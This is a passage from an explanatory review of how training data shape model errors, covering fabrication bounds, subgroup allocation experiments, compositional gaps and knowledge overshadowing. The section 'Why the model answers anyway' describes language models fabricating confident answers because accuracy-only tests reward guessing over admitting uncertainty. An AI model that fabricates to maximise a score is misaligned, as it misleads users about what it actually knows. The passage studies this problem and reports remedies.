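The theory's weak point is its assumption that the training data give no clue about which statements missing from them are true. Das and Srivastava relaxed this assumption in a small experiment, in which simple models learned from 2,350 customer reviews and then generated new text. The share of generated text that was new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual claims.

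### Facts that follow a pattern

A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having read that comparison. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong. The same is true of facts about the lunches of someone who eats the same meal in the same place every day. When a pattern makes some unread statements much more likely than others, a model can produce new statements that are mostly true. The missing mass, which measures how often unread facts come up, then no longer measures how often the model will be wrong.

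Many facts are only partly predictable. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, define a "frontier" of statements that a model has not read, and that its training data make plausible but do not settle. If each frontier statement a model produces has a probability γ of being true, the model will produce γ/(1 − γ) true ones for every false one. That is one true statement for every false one if γ is 50%, and three if γ is 75%.

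Researchers trained language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training sets were the same size but had different singleton rates, where a singleton was a set of chemical elements that appeared in only one example. Models trained with more singletons correctly proposed more materials that entered a database only after the training data ended. This held when the researchers kept the number of different element sets constant. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, a higher singleton rate led to more correct new formulas and more wrong ones.

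Facts about people are often partly predictable too. A model that guesses a woman from Oslo speaks Norwegian will usually be right. But such guesses are unreliable when the pattern does not hold for the subgroup in question, as with the hospital's older rural patients. Suppose a model learns from biographies of a town's male engineers, all of whom attended a college that did not admit women. The model may then name that college for every female engineer from the town. Its errors will be consistent, so asking the same question several times will not expose them.

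### What the bound implies for a subgroup

Kalai and Vempala extended their theorem to several types of fact, such as article references and social media posts, with a separate singleton count for each. The extension can also apply to groups of people. The numbers below are invented for illustration and describe a training set of 100,000 statements of facts that follow no pattern.

| Statements about | Number | Singletons | Singleton rate |
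|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Minority | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Both | 100,000 | 15,000 | 15% |

A calibrated base model trained on these statements should fabricate at least about 15% of the time overall. The rate is about 60% for statements about the minority, but only if the model is also calibrated within the minority.

Overall calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose unread facts make up 15% of what the model produces about each group, while in the source they make up 10% for the majority and 60% for the minority. The overall share is still 15%, so the two mismatches cancel out and δ can be 0. The model would then fabricate equally often about both groups.

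The bound is also more fragile for the smaller group, because the extended theorem measures everything as a share of the model's whole output, and the minority's singletons are only 6% of that. Miscalibration of 3% of the output would lower the pooled bound from 15% to 12%, but if it all concerned the minority, it would lower the minority's bound from 60% to 30%. Even with perfect calibration, the allowance for chance is 2.2% of the output, which lowers the minority's bound from 60% to 38%.

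Research shows that calibrating confidence scores within groups takes extra work. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) tested scores that estimate whether a model's answer is right. Scores calibrated within both topics and types of reasoning had a lower average squared error than scores calibrated only overall. They also outperformed scores calibrated within topics alone, by 4.5% to 15.0%. These results don't show how well language models are calibrated within groups of people.

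A small group does not always have a high singleton rate. If the 10,000 minority statements repeated the same 500 facts about a few celebrities 20 times each, the minority's singleton rate would be 0, but the model could still be unreliable about everyone else in the group. The theory assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the source states it, so people the source never mentions add nothing to the missing mass, however often users actually ask about them.

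### Why the model answers anyway

None of this means that a finished chatbot must fabricate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never fabricate, but it would not be calibrated. Developers tune base models after pretraining, partly to reduce fabrication, so something else must explain why the tuned models still fabricate. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to judge their models.

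On a test that gives a point only for a right answer, a guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

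Scoring by accuracy alone can also discourage developers from adopting a remedy. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When each wrong answer lost one point, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

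Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when c, the chance of being right, is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. When questions stated scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had never answered. Stating the penalty was therefore not enough to stop the guessing.

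This argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under common scoring rules, but not that those rules made any particular model guess. Training experiments give more direct evidence. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model as much for expressing uncertainty as for answering correctly. Before this training, the open model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects, and these were mostly questions it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

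The training did not fill the gaps in Qwen3-8B's knowledge. It still answered only about 18% of all the PopQA questions correctly. A fabrication of this kind needs both a missing fact and a guess:

fabrication rate = share of facts the model lacks × share of those on which it answers wrongly instead of abstaining

In the invented example, suppose the model lacks 10% of the facts that users ask for about the majority and 60% of those about the minority. If it always guesses, and its guesses are nearly always wrong, those are also its fabrication rates. If developers then tune it to abstain on 90% of the facts it lacks about each group, fabrication falls to 1% for the majority and 6% for the minority. But the model now replies "I don't know" to 54% of questions about the minority, compared with 9% of those about the majority. Better scoring can remove most of the false answers about the minority,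 but the model needs more data or a way to look facts up to answer those questions correctly.

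## Experiments that remove or add a subgroup in a classifier's training data

A classifier may do badly on a subgroup because it learned from few examples of it, because the subgroup's cases are harder to classify, or because its records contain more mistakes. Comparing a model's accuracy across groups can't separate these explanations, but changing the training data can. A researcher trains two copies of a model on datasets that differ only in how many examples come from the subgroup, then tests both on the same members of that subgroup. Hard cases and faulty test records affect both copies equally, so they can't explain a difference in accuracy. Training usually involves some chance, such as random starting weights, so careful researchers repeat each run to see how much the results vary when the data stays the same.

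Researchers can change the number of examples from a subgroup in two ways. They can add examples and leave the rest of the dataset alone, which shows what collecting more data would achieve but also makes the dataset bigger. They can also swap examples, which keeps the total fixed so that size can't explain the result, but each example added from the subgroup replaces one from another group. The fraction of a training set that comes from a subgroup is its subgroup allocation.

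### Hispanic women in a recidivism dataset

In 2018, Asudeh and colleagues ran an early experiment that added records. They used data on 6,889 people that ProPublica had published while investigating racial bias in criminal risk scores. They built a decision tree that used sex, age, race and marital status to predict whether each person had reoffended, a label they derived from the number of prior offences. The dataset contained 100 Hispanic women. The researchers set aside 20 of them at random for testing and trained the tree five times on everyone who was not a Hispanic woman, plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the other Hispanic women.

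With no Hispanic women in the training data, the decision tree correctly classified fewer than half of the 20 it was tested on. Its accuracy on them rose as the researchers added records of Hispanic women, and the gains slowed at around 40 records. Accuracy on the whole population stayed at 76% in all five runs, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the tree's poor accuracy on Hispanic women.

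In a test group of 20 women, each prediction changes the measured accuracy by five percentage points. Fewer than half correct means at most nine, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 26% to 66%. That whole range is below 76%, so the poor starting point is unlikely to be due to chance. The shape of the curve is much less certain. Asudeh and colleagues took the slowdown near 40 as support for the rule of thumb of about 30 records, but replacing a few women in the test group could have moved the slowdown.

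They also removed two other small groups, women and men whom the dataset classed as "other races". The tree was 39% accurate on the women and 59% accurate on the men. The researchers attribute this difference to the men behaving more like the people who remained in the training data. That fits the theory, since a tree with no examples of a combination of attributes has to classify people with that combination like people who share only some of those attributes. But without a comparison run that includes the two groups' records, the women's outcomes could also have been harder to predict.

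### A formula for subgroup size and total size

If other people's records can partly stand in for a subgroup's own, its error should depend on two numbers: how many examples come from the subgroup and how many there are in all. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, expressed this as

error for group g ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

- n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number from all groups.
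- σ² and p describe the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce.
- τ² and q describe the part that examples from any group can reduce.
- δ is the error that remains however much data there is.

Suppose blood pressure rises with age at the same rate in rural and urban patients, but from a different starting level. Records of both groups help a model estimate the rate, but only rural records help it estimate the rural starting level. Rolf and colleagues show that one part of the error for rural patients then shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of rural records, and another part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of records.

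They fitted the formula to five datasets, letting all the constants differ by group, and the results varied widely. In one task, a neural network had to tell whether the subject of a photograph moved by air or by land. The groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). For animals, p was 0.47, so ten times as many animal photographs would cut the group's own part of the error by about two-thirds. The total number of photographs had almost no influence, which suggests that the vehicle photographs did little to help the network classify animals.

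Another task was to predict from census records whether a person earned over $50,000. For women, p was only 0.018, so ten times as many women's records would cut the part of their error that depends on women's records by about 4%. Ten times as many records of any kind would cut the part that depends on the total number of records by about 74%. This agrees with the census experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a model trained on white men predicted Black women's incomes as well as one trained on Black women. But a term that falls by only 4% with ten times the data is almost constant, so the fit could not clearly distinguish it from δ.

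Rolf and colleagues also varied each subgroup's share of the training data while holding the total fixed. The overall error on the photographs rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of the training set or more than 80%. The overall error of a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. At other shares the overall error hardly changed, even where the errors for the separate groups changed considerably.

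The formula also gives the mix that minimises the overall error. If p is the same for every group, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. With equal σ² and p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training examples, because extra examples of a small group reduce its error quickly enough to offset its small weight in the average.

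### Giving rare examples more weight

A developer who can't collect more examples of a group can give the existing ones more weight in training. Rolf and colleagues tested two such methods. Importance weighting adjusts the weight of each record so that each group's influence matches its share of the population. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to reduce the error of whichever group has the highest error.

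Both methods helped most when a group made up a very small share of the training data, but they improved accuracy less than a better mix of data did. Importance weighting made little difference to two random forest models, which average many decision trees, and it worsened predictions of book ratings. Weighting can make ten records count as much as a hundred, but it does not add the variety of a hundred people's records, and it makes the model more sensitive to chance features of the ten.

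The best mix is also hard to estimate from a small sample. Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the formula, and used it to choose the mix for a larger dataset. Averaged over ten trials, the chosen mix gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than either an equal split or the population's proportions. But the recommended share of one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the sample.

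The researchers found an exception to the formula's assumption that more data never does harm. The skin lesion images came from several studies. The largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all its lesions were benign. The researchers tested the network on images from the other studies and measured the probability that it ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. This probability was 0.890 with SONIC in the training data and 0.905 without it, so removing nearly half the training set slightly improved the results on the other studies' images.

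### Subgroups whose allocation hardly matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of these experiments on four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. For each dataset, they trained a base model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 11 sets of equal size in which one subgroup made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They repeated this nine times for each percentage and for every attribute they examined, such as a patient's sex or the type of scanner.

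For each subgroup, they fitted a straight line to its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones) across the 11 allocations. The slopes for the X-rays, skin lesions and comments ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that balanced accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as the allocation goes from 0% to 100%. The table shows some of the results from fine-tuning the whole network, averaged over the two subgroups that each attribute defines.

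| Task | Attribute | Change in accuracy from 0% to 100% allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Sex | 0.4 points |
| | Age (over or under 60) | 0.9 points |
| | Front or side view | 3.4 points |
| Detect malignant skin lesions | Age (over or under 50) | 4.9 points |
| | Sex | 5.8 points |
| | Source of the image | 12.9 points |
| Detect toxic comments | Comment mentions gender | 2.3 points |
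| | Comment mentions race | 3.7 points |
| | Comment mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 points |

Random splits of the data, for which the allocation can't matter, gave values between −1.0 and 0.8 points. The results for sex and age in the X-rays are therefore close to what chance would produce. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data contained any. But the skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data contained none from that source.

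A model given a 0% allocation of a subgroup could still have learned from that subgroup, because the base model had been trained on a random sample of everyone. More than half the X-rays in the dataset come from patients over 60, so the base model had already learned from many of these patients. The effects on the loss, a score that penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, were up to ten times as steep when the researchers trained networks from scratch or fine-tuned all their layers as when they retrained only the last layer.

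On average, the accuracy slopes also varied across the range. In a separate analysis of the loss, slopes were about twice as steep between 0% and 10% and between 90% and 100% as over the full range. The first examples of a subgroup therefore tended to matter more than later ones, as Rolf and colleagues had also found.

### Rarity was a poor predictor of the benefit

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some subgroups benefit more than others from a larger allocation: the subgroup was rare in the base model's training data, the base model did badly on it, or positive cases were unusually common or rare within it.

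None of the three explanations worked across all the datasets. The correlation between how common a subgroup was and how its loss responded to the allocation was 0.06 for the X-rays and −0.10 for the skin lesions. It was 0.59 for the comments, where rarer subgroups tended to gain more, but that figure rests on only 12 subgroups and narrowly missed statistical significance. The other two explanations fitted the comments very well but did not fit the skin lesions at all. Patients with support devices such as tubes or pacemakers were a minority in the X-ray data, yet the model's loss on them did not fall when the researchers fine-tuned it on more of their X-rays.

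The researchers proposed a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer uses that list to assign a label. If healthy older and younger patients have similar representations, and so do sick older and younger patients, a rule that works for one age group will also work for the other. If the representations differ between age groups, the last layer needs examples from both.

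A small network was trained to decide whether red and green digits were even or odd. Colour was irrelevant to the task, and the network represented red and green digits in much the same way. Its accuracy on red digits was almost the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. Accuracy on digits of 5 and over fell sharply when the fine-tuning data contained only lower digits, because learning that 2 is even is little help in recognising an 8. The subgroups in both pairs were equally common in the base data, had equal shares of even digits and started with equal accuracy, so these three usual explanations could not account for the difference.

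### Measuring the separation

Alloula and colleagues measured the separation by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups' representations fall in any one region. It runs from 0, when the representations have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap. The researchers calculated it separately for positive and negative cases and averaged the two. In the digit experiment, it was 0.17 between low and high digits and about half that between red and green ones. The red-green distance was close to the distance between random groups, which is above zero because estimates from limited samples tend to be too high.

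They also derived an upper limit on how much the allocation can matter. Suppose two models share the same representations and differ only in the allocation used to train the last layer. If the distance between the subgroups is at most ε for both positive and negative cases, then

difference in a subgroup's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

For example, if ε is 0.02 and the two models' overall accuracies are 1 percentage point apart, their accuracies on the subgroup can differ by at most 5 points. This limit holds for balanced accuracy. It holds for ordinary accuracy only if positive cases are equally common in both subgroups, because a different mix could make the model predict positives more often. The result guarantees a small effect when the distance is small, but it doesn't guarantee a large effect when the distance is large.

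In the experiments, subgroups with greater separation did tend to be more sensitive to their allocation. Across the datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch. To change the separation directly, they also added a penalty for it while training the base model. The penalty reduced the distance by about 13%, and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This supports a causal role for separation, but the slope was already close to zero without the penalty.

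A more practical test used two large models that other developers had each trained on over a million medical images. The models' representations differed more by X-ray view and procedure than by patient age, ethnicity or gender. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by view or procedure raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

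A developer could therefore measure the separation before paying for new data. However, the measurement requires examples of both subgroups, so it can't assess a combination that has none. It is also less reliable for combinations with few examples; the smallest group of skin lesions contained only 60 images.

The experiments varied one attribute at a time and split each into two broad subgroups, so they show the effect of removing older patients or removing women, but not of removing only older women. They also focused on accuracy, which doesn't measure how confident a model is in its mistakes. Loss does reflect confidence, and it sometimes changed differently from accuracy. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, a larger share of comments mentioning sexual orientation reduced the loss without improving accuracy. The mix of data can therefore change a model's probabilities without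 making its labels more or less accurate.

### Removing combinations instead of groups

Image experiments come closer to the case of the missing older women, because researchers can generate every combination of attributes and then leave some out of the training data. Uselis and colleagues trained networks to name two attributes of each image, such as colour and shape. The training images included every colour and every shape, but not every pairing.

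In the first test, each attribute had three values, and each value appeared in two of its three possible pairings. The networks were almost perfect on the pairings they had seen but much less accurate on the missing ones. For example, accuracy in recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78% when a digit appeared in a colour it had not been paired with in training. The drop was smaller for some other attributes, at 3% for an object's orientation in one dataset and 17% for an object's colour in another.

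The researchers then quadrupled the number of training images without adding any pairings. Accuracy on the missing pairings was still 60% to 80% lower than on the familiar ones. The task was especially hard because each colour in the training data appeared with only one shape. A network could therefore name the shape correctly from its colour alone, much like the classifier that learned to recognise dogs by their dark coats, and more images of the same pairings could not reveal the mistake.

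Accuracy on the missing pairings rose sharply as the training data included more of the possible pairings. It was no better than chance when the data included fewer than about 10% of them, reached 60% to 80% with 25% to 75% of them, and passed 90% on most of the datasets with more than 75%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the version of each network that was most accurate on the missing pairings, which a developer could not do in practice. Large models already trained on other images did better than networks trained from scratch, but they also improved as the pairings became more varied.

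Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, studied how far a missing combination of attributes is from the nearest one in the training data. If no training image shows a small blue cube, the data may still contain small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes, each of which shares two of the three attributes. A harder test also withholds combinations such as all small cubes and all blue cubes, so the nearest training images share only one attribute with it.

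Across six datasets and more than 5,000 training runs, accuracy on missing combinations usually rose with the number of shared attributes. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, but none properly handled attribute values missing from the training data, such as a new colour. The same gap in the data can also cause more errors in one type of network than in another. A new type that processes each attribute more independently was 23% more accurate than standard networks, with only 16% more parameters.

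These experiments test how well models recognise visible attributes, not how well they predict an outcome, such as the hospital's complication, that depends on how attributes interact.

### Aircraft and uneven combinations

Combinatorial testing, a related method from software engineering, checks how a program behaves when particular settings occur together. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes its use on satellite images of aircraft. Researchers left out one combination of image conditions at a time, trained a new model from scratch on a dataset of the same size, and compared its results on test images with and without that combination.

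Image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both the share of aircraft the model found and the share of its detections that were correct. Season affected only the share it found, and camera angle affected neither. The researchers compared different test images, so some of the difference could come from harder images rather than missing data, although they looked for statistically reliable differences across the combinations.

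To adapt a model to a new location, researchers in another experiment added a small number of images from there to its training data. Images chosen to supply missing combinations improved accuracy more than the same number chosen at random. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) similarly reports that models trained on digit images selected for coverage were more robust than models trained on random samples.

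Such tests often treat a combination as covered if it occurs even once. One test can expose a fault in ordinary software, but a model learns from repetition. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, therefore studied how often each combination appeared. Their pilot study, by Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used one public dataset and several traditional learning algorithms.

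Making some combinations of attributes much more common than others lowered performance in some cases and raised it in others. Standard measures of how much a model relies on each attribute did not predict which would happen, and adding more data did not always offset the effect. Because these results come from a single dataset, they can't show how often skewed data helps, but they do show that balancing the data doesn't always improve a model.

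### Why the same change can help, do nothing or do harm

A simple calculation can produce most of these results. Suppose 30% of a subgroup has some outcome, and a model predicts the average rate in its training data for everyone. If the rate is also 30% in the other groups, the prediction is right for the subgroup at any allocation. This resembles the X-ray model's results for age. If the rate in the other groups is 50%, the error for the subgroup depends directly on its allocation:

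| Subgroup allocation | Model's prediction | Error for the subgroup | Error for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 48% | 18 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 100% | 30% | 0 points | 20 points |

Quadrupling the data without changing the mix would leave every error in the table unchanged, just as adding more images of familiar pairings hardly helped with missing ones. The table also shows how skewed data can raise a model's overall score. If the subgroup makes up 10% of the test population, the average error is 3.6 points at an allocation of 10% and 10 points at 50%. Balancing the data would almost halve the subgroup's error but nearly triple the average error. Lanus and colleagues may have observed this kind of trade-off, or the more common combinations in their data may have been more informative.

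If a model can instead distinguish the subgroup and estimates its rate from that group's records alone, the typical error is 14.5 points with ten records, 4.6 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000. The first records reduce the error most, which fits the early rise for the Hispanic women and the steep losses at very small allocations. Balancing the data no longer has to hurt the majority, because the model can learn a separate rate for each group. This is why Rolf and colleagues could find that a small group should make up more than its population share of the data even when the goal is the best overall accuracy.

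Real models fall between these two extremes. They apply some of what they learn to all groups and learn the rest separately for each group, in a balance that depends on the algorithm, the attributes they receive and the data. Rolf and colleagues found that including group membership as an attribute could make accuracy fall more steeply for a group with few examples, probably because the model tried to learn a separate pattern from too little data.

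Rarity therefore causes errors when the subgroup differs from the rest in a way that matters for the task and the model has too few relevant examples to learn the difference. Those examples can come from outside the subgroup. Images of small red cubes and large blue cubes, for instance, can help a model with small blue cubes. But outside examples can also do harm, and adding thousands of benign lesions from another study can make a model worse at recognising malignant ones.

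## Experiments that change the mix of data behind a generative model

In knowledge overshadowing, common facts in a language model's training data override rarer ones. This can happen when a prompt sets two conditions, and the model's answer then meets only the more common one.

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from OLMo-7B, an open model trained on the public text dataset Dolma. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model correctly named Fei-Fei Li, but it also named a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. When asked for male nurses, it listed soccer players and a woman.

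The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in Dolma and none of female ones. The zero can't be literally true, because the model could hardly have named Fei-Fei Li if Dolma contained nothing about her. Counting phrases misses pages that describe a woman's AI research in other words. The ratio of the common version to the rare one also varied widely across the paper's five prompts. In one prompt, the model overlooked the word "not" although the ratio was only 1.6.

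### Fine-tuning at ratios from 10:1 to 100:1

To control the ratio, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on invented facts. In one task, the model learned when certain events happened, and the answers were randomly chosen future years. The training set had 10, 25, 50 or 100 examples of the common kind for each example of the rare kind. The researchers then measured how often the common answer displaced the rare one:

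relative hallucination rate = HR / RR

- HR is the share of questions about rare facts to which the model gives the common answer.
- RR is the share of questions about common facts that it answers correctly.

For example, if a model gets 90% of the common questions right and gives the common answer to 41% of the rare ones, the rate is 41/90, or 46%. Dividing by RR, the 90% in this example, adjusts for models that have not learned even the common facts. The measure does not count other mistakes, so a model that answered every rare question with a random year would score close to zero.

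The rate rose with the ratio in all the tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of an event | Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| | Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Place of an event | Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Gender of a person | Llama-2-7B | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
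| | Mistral-7B | 50.6% | 55.1% | 64.4% | 75.3% |
| | GPT-J-6B | 46.2% | 49.0% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Questions containing "not" | Llama-2-7B | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The models were fine-tuned on every rare fact, so the missing mass, which concerns facts absent from the training data, can't explain these errors. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the error rate further. This resembles the bias that shrinkage can cause in estimates for a small subgroup.

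The tasks are further from the question about female AI scientists than their names suggest, because they do not test whether a model can find people who meet two conditions at once. In a sample from the place task, printed in a later paper from the same group, the answer is "Dubai" for five unrelated events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. A model could get five of the six right by answering "Dubai" to every question about a place. In the gender task, the model is given a description of someone's activity and has to state the person's gender, and the researchers assigned some of the answers artificially. The results show that a common answer spreads to questions with similar wording.

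### A law for the error rate

The later paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, proposes a formula for the relative hallucination rate R. The researchers trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. They varied one quantity at a time and found that

R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀) and R = γ log(S/S₀)

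- P is the imbalance ratio.
- L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets the rare fact apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" does so, and L is 7.
- S is the number of parameters in the model.
- The other symbols are constants fitted to the results.

Under this law, each tenfold increase in P adds the same number of percentage points. For Llama-2-7B on dates, the rate rose 24.8 points between 10:1 and 100:1. A straight line between those two results on a logarithmic scale would give 55.6% at 25:1 and 63.0% at 50:1, but the measured rates were 50.4% and 58.8%. The same line would reach 100% at about 1,500:1, so the law can hold only over a limited range.

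Zhang and colleagues used the law fitted to random tokens to predict the HR of models fine-tuned on sentences. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the true value on average, which is like predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. That is impressive given how different the two kinds of data are, but the tests were small. Each sentence task had only ten rare statements at each ratio, so one answer could move HR by ten points in a single run, though the researchers averaged five runs.

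The evidence on model size is weaker than the evidence on the ratio. Llama-2-7B did much worse than Pythia-410M in the fine-tuning tests, but the two models differ in more than size. The 2024 paper also compares five sizes of Pythia on random tokens. The average rate was between 77% and 79% for models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and 82% for the model with 2.8 billion. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest.

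The number of rare statements was the same at every ratio, and only the number of common ones grew. A model can therefore make more errors about a group even when the amount of training data about that group stays the same. In the classifier experiments, by contrast, extra data about other groups usually did little harm.

### Recovering a rare fact without new data

The 2025 paper also describes a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a model chooses its next word and requires no further training. CoDA removes one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If the predictions barely change, the model is probably ignoring that token. CoDA then gives each candidate for the next word a new score:

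score = ln(probability with the full prompt) − ln(probability without the ignored token)

Suppose a user asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. In this invented example, the model gives Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, a probability of 60% and an African researcher 3%. Without the word "African" in the question, the probabilities are 62% and 1%. Bengio's score is ln(60/62), or −0.03, and the African researcher's is ln(3/1), or 1.10, so CoDA chooses the African researcher. It considers only candidates with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability, which excludes most nonsense.

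CoDA raised the share of date questions that a Llama-2 chat model answered correctly from 41.4% to 65.0%. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 40.4%. CoDA lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 42.7% to 41.2%. The gain on dates suggests that the model had stored many of the rare facts it was getting wrong, because CoDA can't supply a fact that a model has never read.

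### Tests of the claim on other models

The five models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024 date from 2021 to 2023. For larger models, the 2025 paper gives only single examples. The Chinese chatbot Qwen named Bengio when asked for a famous African machine learning researcher. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive, but answered 50% when a longer prompt listed the contents of the box. These cases fit the claim about length, but they don't show how common such errors are. The companies' training data are also not available for counting.

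Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, found that overshadowing can be temporary. They trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens and measured the relative rate after each pass through the data. The rate climbed to nearly 100% and later fell. Early in training, the common examples account for most of the total error, so the model learns them first. The rare examples then make up a growing share of the remaining error, and the model begins to learn them too.

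Larger models both started making these errors and recovered from them sooner, so whether a larger model looks worse may depend on when its training stops. Recovery was also faster at higher ratios, which seems to contradict the law. One reason is that Huang and colleagues kept the dataset's size fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare facts to learn. Developers often train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times, so these models may never recover.

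A more recent experiment confirms that frequency affects answers in newer models. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth. They continued training Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Ministral-3, making one shared fact appear more often with one person than with the other. They then asked questions that mentioned the fact and measured how strongly the models favoured the person they had seen with it more often.

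The preference grew with the imbalance in all three models, but by very different amounts. At the greatest imbalance, the preference, measured as a difference in log probability per token, was 0.564 for Ministral-3, 0.232 for Qwen2.5 and 0.064 for Llama-3.2. The wording of the question therefore changed the relative probability of the two names by a factor of about 1.8 per token in Ministral-3, but only about 1.07 in Llama-3.2. A shift as small as the one in Llama-3.2 will change few answers unless the two names were already close in probability.

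Tong and colleagues also examined 454 wrong and 612 right answers about real scientists. The association between a word in the question and one of the two candidates was about as strong in the right answers (0.319) as in the wrong ones (0.337). The two sets differed more in how often two keywords pointed to opposite candidates, which happened in 19.3% of pairs in the wrong answers and 13.7% in the right ones. A strong association with a common subject therefore doesn't cause an error unless the rest of the question also provides too little support for the right answer.

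Medical coding provides some evidence against a general link between frequency and fabrication. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 on matching phrases in medical notes to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of answers with an invented code was −0.04, so frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. But the researchers counted concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not in the models' training data. They also used a correlation that measures how well a straight line fits the raw counts. A few very common concepts can dominate this measure and hide the relationship the law predicts, which is linear in the logarithm of frequency.

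Together, the controlled experiments are good evidence that a common association can displace a rarer one. But every experiment that changed the frequencies used invented facts or random tokens, so they are little help in estimating how many errors about real groups arise this way.

### A model that added and removed tumours

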